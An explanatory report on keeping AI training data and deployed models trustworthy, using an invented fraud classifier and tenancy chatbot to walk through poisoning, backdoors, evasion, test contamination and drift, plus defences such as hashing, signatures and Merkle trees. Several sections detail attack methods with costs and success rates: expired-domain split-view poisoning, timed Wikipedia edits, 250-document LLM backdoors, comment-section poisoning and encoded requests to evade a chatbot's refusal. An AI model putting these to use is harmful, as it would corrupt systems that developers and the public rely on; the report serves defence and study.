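# Keeping AI data and deployed models trustworthy: poisoning, evasion, outdated models and repeated testing

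## How AI data and models lose their integrity

A machine-learning system learns its rules from examples instead of having people write them. To build software that detects fraudulent claims, an insurer gives a program several years of past claims, each labeled honest or fraudulent. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its classifications match the labels. The insurer can then run the resulting model on claims that nobody has judged yet.

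Software that learns rules from examples depends on data integrity, the degree to which people can trust data because they know where it came from and that nobody has changed it without authority. Anyone who can alter the examples can change the rules the software learns. A model can also go wrong when nobody has tampered with its examples. The test used to measure it may be faulty, someone may disguise an input to fool it, or the world may change until its answers are no longer right.

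The examples from here on use two invented systems, and all figures for them are fictitious. The first is a motor insurer's fraud classifier. It labels each new claim honest or suspect, investigators look into the suspect ones, and every month the insurer retrains the model on the latest claims. The second is a city's public chatbot, which answers questions on tenancy law. It runs on a large language model (a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce more text), which the city rents from a vendor.

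### Training, validation and test data

Before training starts, the developer divides the available examples into training, validation and test data. The model learns from the training data. The developer then compares several versions of the model on the validation data, keeps the best one, and measures its performance on the test data, which were not used in either earlier step.

The third set is needed because choosing the version with the best validation score tends to make that score overstate the version's accuracy. Suppose the insurer trains twenty versions of its classifier, and each gets 15 claims in every thousand wrong in the long run. On any particular thousand validation claims, some versions will do better than others by luck. If their mistakes are independent, the luckiest of the twenty will typically make only about eight. The insurer picks that version and records an accuracy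 of 99.2%, when the true figure is 98.5%. (Versions trained on the same data share many of their mistakes, which narrows the gap.) A fresh set of claims gives an unbiased estimate, but only until someone uses it to choose a version.

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies advise developers to keep their training, development and evaluation sets free of overlap.

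After testing, the model is deployed and starts to process real inputs. The fraud classifier repeats this whole cycle every month. The chatbot depends on a longer series of steps. The vendor trained the language model on text from the web. The city then trained it further (called fine-tuning) on enquiries that its housing office had already answered. Each time someone asks a question, the software fetches passages from a store of statutes and leaflets and gives them to the model along with the question. Several parties control these steps, and the city can inspect only some of the steps.

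### Poisoning and evasion

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts deliberate attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, control and knowledge. It treats predictive systems, such as the fraud classifier, separately from generative ones, such as the chatbot. An attacker may want to make a system useless to everyone, make it give the answers the attacker wants, or extract private information from it. Attackers of generative systems may also want to get round the limits on what the system will produce.

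In a poisoning attack, someone deliberately adds or alters data before or during training so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The crudest form degrades the model's performance overall. In an early case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output only on a few chosen inputs.

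A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The first published example, from 2017, targeted image classifiers. The researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

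A fraud ring could do much the same to the insurer without breaking into anything. Its members file small, genuine claims through a friendly garage, which includes the phrase "courtesy wash included" in every repair description. The insurer finds nothing wrong, pays, and records the claims as honest. At the next retraining, the model learns to associate the phrase with honest claims. The ring then puts the phrase into a fraudulent claim. Vassilev and colleagues call this a clean-label attack, because the attacker supplies the examples and somebody else labels them. It usually takes more poisoned examples than an attack in which the attacker also sets the labels, but they consider it more realistic. They also note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. A customer can meet both requirements by filing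 claims with a company that retrains its model every month.

Poisoning is hard in practice, and the taxonomy contains only a handful of real incidents. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours in 2016. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Others submitted near-identical samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform to make the malware-checking service VirusTotal misclassify it. In each case, the attackers acted after the model's first release and relied on it continuing to learn from new data.

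Vassilev and colleagues also count tampering with the model itself as poisoning. This concerns the city more than the insurer. Researchers have shown that a backdoor in a pre-trained model can survive the buyer's own fine-tuning. The city could therefore do everything right with its own data and still deploy a model with a backdoor.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a deployed model misjudges it, without changing the model. Much of the research concerns image changes that are found by mathematical optimisation and are too small for a person to see. Real attackers often use simpler methods. Researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 evasive ones, in which attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred the images.

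The taxonomy uses other names for attacks on a deployed chatbot. In a direct prompting attack, the user writes the manipulative text. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides it in a document that the system will read. Indirect prompt injection also includes planting false documents in a chatbot's reference store, which researchers call "knowledge base poisoning" although no training takes place. The city can repair the chatbot by removing a false leaflet from the store, but deleting false training data does not remove their effect from a model already trained on them.

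In the taxonomy, "testing data control" means the power to alter the input a deployed model receives, not the power to tamper with the test data that a developer keeps back.

### Faulty tests and drift

Failures without an attacker fall outside NIST's taxonomy by design, and that leaves out a good deal of what goes wrong.

A test can be faulty in two ways. In contamination, the training data contain test questions or their answers, so the model can score well by remembering them. The test data may also contain wrong answers, which penalise a model for being right. Someone could introduce either fault on purpose, for example to make a product look better, but either can also result from carelessness. A developer who trusts the results of a faulty test may choose the worse of two models.

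Drift is a change over time, relative to the training data, in the inputs a system receives or in the right answers to them. The model itself does not change. The causes NSA lists include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, a type of malware that is new to an anti-virus product, and a merger that makes normal staff behaviour look like an intrusion. A model is outdated when drift leaves it giving answers that were right for an earlier state of the world, the law or technology.

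The agencies say that gradual change suggests drift, and abrupt change suggests that someone is trying to compromise the model. This is a reasonable first guess, but drift can also be abrupt, as when a new statute takes effect or, in the agencies' own example, when data switches between miles and kilometres. Attackers, such as a fraud ring, may also make changes slowly to avoid detection.

A table in the same guidance lists risks at the six stages of a system's life: planning, data collection, building, validation, deployment and operation. Risks from outside data suppliers appear at every stage. Maliciously modified data appear from collection onwards, which makes sense for a system that keeps taking in new data. The agencies want developers to validate again each time new data or user feedback enters the model. Drift appears only in the last two stages. The table has no entry for faulty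 tests, even at the validation stage, so an insurer could work through all of it and still report an inflated score.

Here is how each failure might reach the two invented systems.

| Failure | Fraud classifier | Tenancy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | A bribed clerk records a ring's proven frauds as honest just before the monthly retraining. | A landlords' website publishes hundreds of pages with a false rule on deposits, and the vendor collects them as training text. |
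| Backdoor | "Courtesy wash included" makes any claim look honest. | The vendor's model arrives with a hidden habit: if a question names a certain letting agency, it calls the agency's fees lawful. |
| Contamination | A customer files the same claim twice, and one copy lands in the training data and the other in the test data. | The city posts its test questions and answers online, where the vendor picks them up. |
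| Wrong answers in the test data | Claims that nobody investigated count as honest, and some were frauds. | The official who wrote the answer key misread the rule on subletting. |
| Evasion | A claimant has learned that the model distrusts large repair bills, and splits one into several small ones. | A landlord asks in encoded text for a threatening letter that the chatbot refuses to write when asked in plain English. |
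| Drift | Fraudsters move from staged collisions to faked battery faults in electric cars, which barely occur in the training data. | The legislature doubles the notice period for evictions, and the chatbot still gives the old one. |

### Why one accuracy figure misses them

Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the model's answer matches the recorded answer, so it depends only on the model, the test inputs and the recorded answers.

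Suppose the insurer's test data contain 10,000 past claims, 200 of them fraudulent. The classifier catches 150 of the frauds, misses the other 50, and wrongly flags 100 honest claims. It therefore makes 150 mistakes, which gives it an accuracy of 98.5%.

If the model now has the backdoor but behaves as before on every claim without the phrase, its accuracy can change by at most the share of test claims that contain the phrase. No claim in this test set contains it, so the score is still 98.5%. A real poisoned model would differ a little on ordinary claims too, but chance alone moves the count of mistakes by about a dozen between samples of this size, so ten extra mistakes would not stand out. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning that degrades a whole model usually shows up in standard performance measures, whereas an effective backdoor needs a trigger so rare in normal operation that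 the system's ordinary performance does not suffer.

The test score misses evasion for a different reason. The people who filed the old claims were not trying to beat this model. Suppose every fraudster now learns to evade it. The score on the test data stays at 98.5%, because those claims do not change. Even a new measurement on 10,000 live claims with the same mix would give a respectable-looking 97%, with 200 missed frauds and 100 false alarms. Yet the model would be catching no fraud, and a program that called every claim honest would score higher, at 98%.

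The chatbot answers 368 of its 400 test questions correctly, or 92%. If 200 of those questions had leaked into its training data and it got them all right from memory, it got only 168 of the other 200 right. That rate, 84%, is the better estimate of how often it will answer a tenant's new question correctly.

Suppose instead that the 92% score involved no leak, but the notice period then changed. Forty of the test questions depend on the notice period, and the chatbot had answered all forty correctly under the old law. As long as the city keeps using the old answer key, the chatbot's unchanged answers will still score 92%, although only 82% are correct under the current law. Worse, a corrected chatbot that gave the new notice period would score 82% on the old test, so a city that relied on the score would keep the outdated model and reject the corrected one.

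*Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), asks designers to plan for a sudden rise in the error rate, whether from an attack, unfamiliar inputs or drift, and warns them not to rely on the model to detect it.

Retraining on recent data is the obvious way to correct drift, but it also gives attackers a way to poison the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe this problem in software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because the normal signals shift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during this data collection can train the detector to ignore a real attack later. The insurer has the same problem because it retrains every month to keep up with new kinds of fraud, and fraudsters wrote some of the claims it retrains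 on.

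## Recording where data came from and checking that they have not changed

The insurer can make sure that the claims it trains on are the ones it received, even though it cannot stop fraudsters from filing claims. To do this, it needs provenance, a record of where each item came from and what people have done to it since. It also needs a way to compare the current file with the one it collected.

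NSA and its partners recommend ten practices for securing AI data. They advise organisations to use reliable sources and track provenance, verify data in storage and in transit, sign every revision, compute on trusted infrastructure, classify data and restrict access, encrypt them, store them on certified devices, use privacy-preserving techniques such as masking personal details, erase old drives securely, and keep reassessing the risks. Most of these keep people from reading or reaching the data. The first three let the insurer show afterwards that a file has not changed. Encryption alone would not, because a clerk with the key can decrypt a file, edit it and encrypt it again.

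### From the inventory to the training run

The work starts with an inventory of data sources. For the fraud classifier, these are the claim forms, the garages' invoices, the investigators' findings and a vehicle database the insurer buys. For each source, the insurer records an owner, how and when the data arrive, and what each field means. The NSA counts missing descriptions as a security risk because people misread unexplained data. The insurer should therefore record that the label "honest" sometimes means only that nobody investigated the claim.

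Next, the insurer computes a cryptographic hash of each claim as it arrives. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Two files could in principle share a code, but nobody knows a practical way to produce such a pair. A matching code therefore shows that a file is identical to the one hashed earlier. Digital Corpora's *SHA2-256 and SHA3-256* explains how the archive's users can check their downloads this way.

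A hash does not show who computed it, so anyone who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can make the two match. A digital signature guards against this. The signer combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly these data, but not that this person was authorized to use it. NSA recommends signing the original data and having whoever makes a later revision sign it, in both cases with algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

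The insurer could sign 12,000 claims one by one, but separate signatures would not reveal that somebody had deleted a claim. A Merkle tree solves this problem. The program joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one code, the root, remains. For four claims with hashes h₁ to h₄, where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", the root is

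H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) ).

If anyone alters, adds, removes or reorders a claim, the root changes, so one signature on the root covers the whole file. Someone holding the file can also use the tree to prove that a particular claim belongs to the signed set without revealing the others. To check the first claim, an auditor needs only that claim, h₂ and H(h₃ ‖ h₄). Because each level halves the number of hashes, a proof for one of 12,000 claims needs at most 14 of them.

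The insurer then records the signed root, and every later change, in an append-only log. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so nobody can rewrite an old entry without breaking all the later ones. An administrator who controls the whole log could still recompute the chain, so someone outside the department, such as the internal auditor, keeps a copy of the latest hash. NSA advises developers to store even a cropped or resized image as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one, but accepts that they may have to delete material that is no longer relevant. If the log holds only hashes and the claims are stored elsewhere, the insurer can delete a customer's claim without breaking the chain.

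The last step comes before each training run. The NSA's rule is to verify the database's certificate when the run accesses it and, if the check fails, to abort the training and audit the whole database. The insurer should also recompute the root from the claims, since a certificate may confirm only that the program has reached the right database.

### A claims file that fails its check

On 1 October, the insurer exports September's 12,000 claims, and the claims manager signs the root. On 5 October, the monthly training program runs its checks.

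| What the program compares | Recorded on 1 October | Found on 5 October | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the record | Claims manager's key | Valid | Pass |
| Latest log entry, against the auditor's copy | 51d0… | 51d0… | Pass |
| Number of claims | 12,000 | 12,000 | Pass |
| Root computed from the claims | 7c1e… | a94b… | Fail |

The program stops before the model trains on any claims, and last month's model stays in service. This happens automatically, and the head of the modelling team cannot override it, even with a deadline to meet.

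Comparing the hashes of individual claims shows that 41 have changed. In 38 of them, an engineer converted foreign repair bills into the local currency and forgot to log it. In the other three, someone using a clerk's account changed the outcome from "fraud" to "honest".

The claims manager, who owns the data, decides which changes were legitimate. She accepts the 38 conversions, which the engineer signs as a revision, and restores the three outcomes from the signed copy. The security officer decides whether to treat the matter as an attack and orders a check of everything else the clerk's account touched, including earlier months. Training restarts once the claims manager has signed the new root and the log contains it.

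The strict rule lets an attacker who cannot poison the model block its retraining by changing one comma a month. The program could instead drop the claims that fail and train on the rest, but then an attacker could choose which claims to keep out of the training data. With only 41 claims in question, it is better to stop and have people examine them.

### What a valid signature leaves open

If the clerk had changed the three outcomes on 30 September, every check would have passed, because the claims manager would have signed the false labels along with the true ones. The insurer should therefore hash each finding when the investigator closes the case, rather than wait for the monthly export. Even that would not help against the "courtesy wash included" claims, which are genuine and have not been altered since they arrived.

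Eight national agencies, led by Australia's and including the NSA, acknowledge this limit in a guide to AI supply chains, which New Zealand's NCSC-NZ published as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* in March 2026. They write that hashes and signatures verify data only against the source and cannot reveal changes made before publication. They therefore advise organisations to keep outside data on an isolated system and scan them for malicious content and signs of poisoning before moving them to internal systems. The agencies added this advice in the March revision, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of changes (2026). Signatures cannot show how well such scans detect poisoning.

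Content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to a photograph or other media file, have the same limit. They can show where the file came from, what edits people made and which tools they used. For the insurer, they could show that a photograph of a dented door came from a particular camera and that nobody had retouched it, but not that the collision was an accident. NSA quotes a similar caution that the metadata alone do not establish whether content is true.

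### Datasets that list web addresses

The insurer keeps its claims on its own computers, but many developers who train on web data start with only a list of web addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied ten image datasets of this kind, which give a caption or label for each address. The publishers do not distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so each user downloads them afresh, sometimes years after the publisher made the list.

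After a dataset of image addresses and captions is published, some owners let their domain names expire. Whoever buys an expired domain can put any image at its listed addresses. Researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher saw one image and the user downloads another. The buyer cannot change the captions, but can read them beforehand and choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

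Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two of the larger datasets. That is roughly 40,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. The NSA repeats the $60 figure and says that in many instances about $1,000 would buy enough control for effective poisoning. Even a newly released dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, an attacker could already have bought domains holding 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000 in total.

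To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, and returned an error message instead of an image each time. On their own computers, they trained a model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images for each of ten targets, and six of the ten attacks worked. They also searched two of the datasets for domains that had new owners and now served different images. They found only one, whose new owner was showing advertisements. The attack was cheap and feasible, but they found no sign that anyone had carried it out.

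Reviewers for a security conference objected to the paper because the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection. Their reply is convincing, because even publishing hashes had not been enough. Two older collections of face images, PubFig and FaceScrub, included hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection checked the images against them.

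By the paper's 2024 revision, publishers of six of the datasets had added SHA-256 hashes of the images, and the most widely used download program could check them if users turned that option on. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Buyers of datasets should also ask exactly what the publisher has hashed, because LAION had earlier published hashes of only the addresses and captions, which stay the same when somebody swaps the image. The $60 and $1,000 estimates are now out of date, because domain prices have changed and users of those six datasets can block the attack by turning on the check.

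### Snapshots of openly edited sites

Many language models learn from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so an attacker who edits at a random moment will probably fail. But developers train on snapshots of the site, and Carlini and colleagues found that the English edition's snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month. In an attack they call frontrunning, someone times a false edit to be in place when the software copies the page. The edit then stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site ten minutes later.

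The attacker has to know when the software will copy a particular article. The software worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a nearly constant speed, so an article copied five hours into one snapshot would be copied about five hours into the next. Most predictions made this way were accurate to within half an hour. About 32% of the corrections the researchers examined came more than an hour after the edit.

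They estimated from these measurements that 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in the snapshot. This estimate was conservative because they counted an edit only if it came before the earliest moment the software could have copied the article, and weighted it by its chance of surviving until the latest moment the software could have done so. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, partly because smaller editions take less time to copy and so have more predictable schedules.

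NSA's guidance says that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. That would require a false edit to every article, and the researchers who made the estimate expected bans and editing limits to prevent such an attack. They made no edits to test it, and they chose the best timing with hindsight. But 6.5% may be too low for an attacker who targets one article, because the estimate allows only one attempt and the attacker could keep restoring the false text.

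Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In May 2025, the NSA still described snapshots as being taken twice a month at known times.

### What the defences cost

Hash checks stop split-view poisoning completely, but they also reject many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues compared an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, with what was online in 2023. They found that 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Site owners often resize, crop and recompress images, which changes their hashes. A developer who insists on exact matches would lose two thirds of the dataset, which helps explain why LAION made its hashes optional. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more images,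 but they offer little protection because an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match one.

The NSA asks publishers to periodically download the listed data again and remove or review anything that has changed. For Conceptual Captions, that would mean reviewing 1.8 million images.

To defend against frontrunning, in which an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a whole day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a false edit made at a random time would have about a 10% chance of entering the snapshot. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in that time. The researchers report that editors catch half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Both defences depend on someone noticing the false edit, so they are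 weakest for articles with few readers, languages with few editors, and subtle changes that look correct to a human reviewer.

Freshly crawled web pages are even harder to protect. A hash check needs a trusted earlier copy, which doesn't exist for a page that nobody has collected before, and the first copy may already be poisoned. A large change between two visits is also weak evidence of poisoning, since honest owners rewrite their pages too. Hashing a page when it is crawled is still worthwhile because it records what the developer collected and helps the developer find and remove that page later if its source turns out to be bad.

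A developer who has no original to compare against can require a statement or captioned image to appear on many different sites before accepting it. This forces an attacker to poison more sites, but it also excludes true facts that few sites publish. A rule on deposits that applies in one city may appear only on the council's website, so a developer who requires ten sources will discard it. The landlords' false version could pass the same test if they publish it on ten domains. The NSA still recommends checking that sites agree, and advises organisations that cannot vet crawled data properly not to use such data for now.

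### Data and models from suppliers

The city can check even less, because its vendor chose the training data. Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2026) found that organisations increasingly rely on outside models, software libraries and cloud services, which makes provenance harder to trace.

NSA advises customers to ask the model's developer for assurances about its data sources and to consider requiring a formal certificate that the system is free of known compromised data. A vendor that has never looked for poisoned data can honestly sign such a certificate. NSA also says that developers should ideally describe how they filter their data and provide test results, which would give the city more information.

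NCSC-NZ and its partners want organisations to require an AI bill of materials, a list of a system's components that includes its training data sources and known limitations. They also recommend keeping a register of tested and approved model versions. If the city receives the model as a file, it can record the hash of each approved version. It should ask for a file format that stores only the model's numbers, because some formats can also carry malicious code that runs when somebody loads the model. If the model runs only on the vendor's servers, the city has no file to hash and needs a contract that obliges the vendor to announce every change.

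NCSC warns in *Machine learning principles* that an adversary can use details of a system's data and parent model to prepare an attack. The city can reduce this risk by obtaining the bill of materials under a confidentiality agreement rather than asking the vendor to publish it.

The city can check the documents in its own part of the system more easily than a developer can check data crawled from the web. The government's official edition is a trusted original for the statutes in the chatbot's reference store. The housing office can compare each statute with that edition, sign a list of the statutes' hashes, and have the software reject any document whose hash is not on the list. The leaflets have no such original, so an official has to read each one before its hash goes on the list.

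## Estimating exposure to poisoned training data

The city's vendor may have trained the model on web pages, contractors' examples and user comments. The city has no trusted original to compare these with, so it has to estimate its exposure, which depends on who could have added poisoned items, how many they could have added, and whether anyone would have noticed.

### Who can write to the data and who reviews them

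A language model gets most of its text in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses enormous amounts of public web text. Other people's text can also reach the model later. Suppose the city hires a firm to write example answers for fine-tuning, adds a feedback button, and lets the chatbot remember earlier conversations. The city's list of routes for outside text might then look like this.

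| Route | Who can write to it | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages used in pretraining | Anyone with a website, or with access to a comment form on someone else's | The vendor's automatic filters |
| Contractors' examples | Staff of the firm that writes the model answers | A housing officer, who reads one answer in twenty |
| User feedback | Any tenant or landlord who clicks "helpful" or "not helpful" | Nobody |
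| Retrieved documents | Housing officials, or anyone with a website if the chatbot also searches the web | The housing office for its own store, nobody for the web |
| Stored memory | The user, and the author of any page or email the chatbot reads for the user | Nobody |

User feedback, even if it is only a click, becomes a training label if the vendor later trains on it. For example, landlords could mark every correct answer about deposits "not helpful". The NSA wants organisations to secure user feedback to the same standards as training data.

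A retrieved document can change a chatbot's answers within hours. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page with an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Developers need far longer than a day to collect text, train a model and release it, so although the post's title refers to training data, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching the web.

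An assistant with memory saves notes from one conversation and reads them in later ones. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that a manipulative prompt usually stops working when the conversation ends, whereas a false memory can affect a conversation weeks later. He recommends recording where each memory came from and when, and reviewing or deleting those that nobody has verified. He warns that a single test of an assistant is a poor guide to how it will behave after weeks of accumulated memory. So far, he says, security researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning more than attackers have used it. These are his opinions as someone in the security business, and he offers no measurements.

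### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure poison in pretraining data as a percentage. One earlier experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the text. Developers train larger models on more text, so larger models seemed safer because an attacker would have to supply more poison to reach the same percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage.

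The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, which made eight set-ups. They ran each set-up three times with 100, three times with 250 and three times with 500 poisoned documents.

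The documents planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish when the trigger appeared. To test for it, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary text excerpts with and without the trigger. They compared the perplexity of the outputs, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training.

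Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, equal to 0.0035% of the clean training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of the largest model's text would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta lets anyone download, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, and the poisoned models did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned ones. The city should therefore count how many answers any one contractor's employee can write, and not assume that a low percentage is safe. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers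 could infiltrate contractors, although there is less research on the feasibility of this than of planting text on the web.

The research does not establish 250 documents as a general threshold. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and earlier researchers found it harder to plant flaws in code or get round a model's safety limits. The team tested the pretrained models before the further training that turns them into assistants, so it does not know whether the backdoors would survive that training. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the research, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. ExecutiveGov therefore overstates the finding when it reports that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model of any size.

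Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into a training set, rather than writing enough of it. It considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model. But this helps only developers who inspect them.

### Whether clean data dilute the poison

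The joint guidance from NSA and its partners, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published, advises developers to add enough clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. The agencies say this works only when there are few poisoned examples, and only during training, so it cannot repair a finished model.

For backdoors, the evidence is against this advice. Souly and colleagues trained 600-million-parameter models on half the normal amount of text, the normal amount and double that amount, and the backdoor began to work after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time. The same was true of the 2-billion-parameter models. These same-size comparisons are stronger evidence than a comparison between the 13-billion-parameter model and the smallest one, because the larger model saw far more clean text but larger models may also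 need fewer examples to learn something.

Clean data did help when it came after the poisoned data. In a separate experiment, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In ordinary pretraining, poisoned pages can appear at any point, including the last day. To get this benefit, a developer needs to finish training on data it trusts, and should still test whether the backdoor is gone.

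Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, offer a possible explanation for why clean data sometimes dilute poison and sometimes do not. They study the damage to a model's general quality instead of backdoors. They define the damage, Δ, as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text compared with an unpoisoned model, and find that in their own training runs it roughly follows

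Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share of the training text and C is a constant. If the exponent a is 2, halving the share of poison cuts the damage to a quarter. If a is 0.5, the developer has to cut the share to a quarter just to halve the damage. In the training runs, a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the stage of training.

The researchers solved a much simpler model to see where such exponents could come from. In this model, each example carries information about one of many separate features. If each feature has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned example can outweigh them. Reducing the share of poison then leaves fewer features damaged, but the damage to each of those is just as bad. If all features have many clean examples, those examples dilute the poison's effect on every feature.

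The exponent is q/(q+2) when clean examples are scarce and 2−2/q when they are plentiful, where q is higher the rarer extreme values are in the clean data. With q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the share of poison to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth if clean examples are scarce and to a hundredth if they are plentiful. When q is below about 1.24, the exponent is instead higher when clean examples are scarce. The researchers confirmed these exponents in simulations of the simple model, but the connection to real language models is still a hypothesis.

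The theory does not cover backdoors, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to them. A trigger that never appears in ordinary text is like a feature with no clean examples. Adding a million claims without the phrase "courtesy wash included" would give the insurer's model no evidence about that phrase. Fraudulent claims that contain it would help, but the insurer has none until it catches the ring. In the meantime, it can limit how many claims from any one garage enter the training data. The right limit is unknown, since the threshold of 250 comes from language models and may not apply to a fraud classifier. A ring could also get around the limit by using several garages.

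Adding clean data makes more sense when the poisoned data contains false statements about subjects that honest sources also cover. For example, correct web pages about deposits compete directly with the landlords' false ones.

### How much planted text survives filtering

Text on the web has to get through a developer's crawling and filtering before it can affect a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text would survive if attackers planted it in public comment sections. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, and replaced the comments in their own copies with test text, so they posted nothing on real websites. They then processed these copies with tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training set.

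Of the 181,857 pages they scanned, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters were much stricter. Only 28.8% of the pages passed general rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the check for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter, which left 5.5%. The chance that text aimed at a random page would reach the training data was therefore

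0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) The paper compares the 0.13% figure with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison is rough because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering.

At a success rate of 0.13%, it would take about 186,000 attempts on random pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, and nearly all would fail because the page has no comment section. On pages with a comment section, the chance is about 4%, so about 6,300 comments would be enough. Developers should use the second number, since attackers can choose which pages to target. This estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam blocks, which would stop some comments, and it assumes that the crawler visits the pages. The 250 comments also may not have the same effect as the 250 documents in the earlier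 experiment, because the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while those documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but none got through because their content does not appear in the plain text that developers extract. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of false claims. Rewriting would therefore do more to stop the attack that Souly and colleagues tested than to stop the landlords' false rule on deposits.

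To find out whether such comments could influence a model, Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring that company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so between 51% and 57% of the time. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, when poison made up 0.1% of the training text. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers, included no poison in this experiment.

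| Parameters | Increase after pretraining | Increase after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Instruction tuning weakened the effect in every model, especially the larger ones. Each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, so the last two or three points may be due to chance. Even with a hundredth as much poison, the increase in the largest model before instruction tuning was still 11.2 points.

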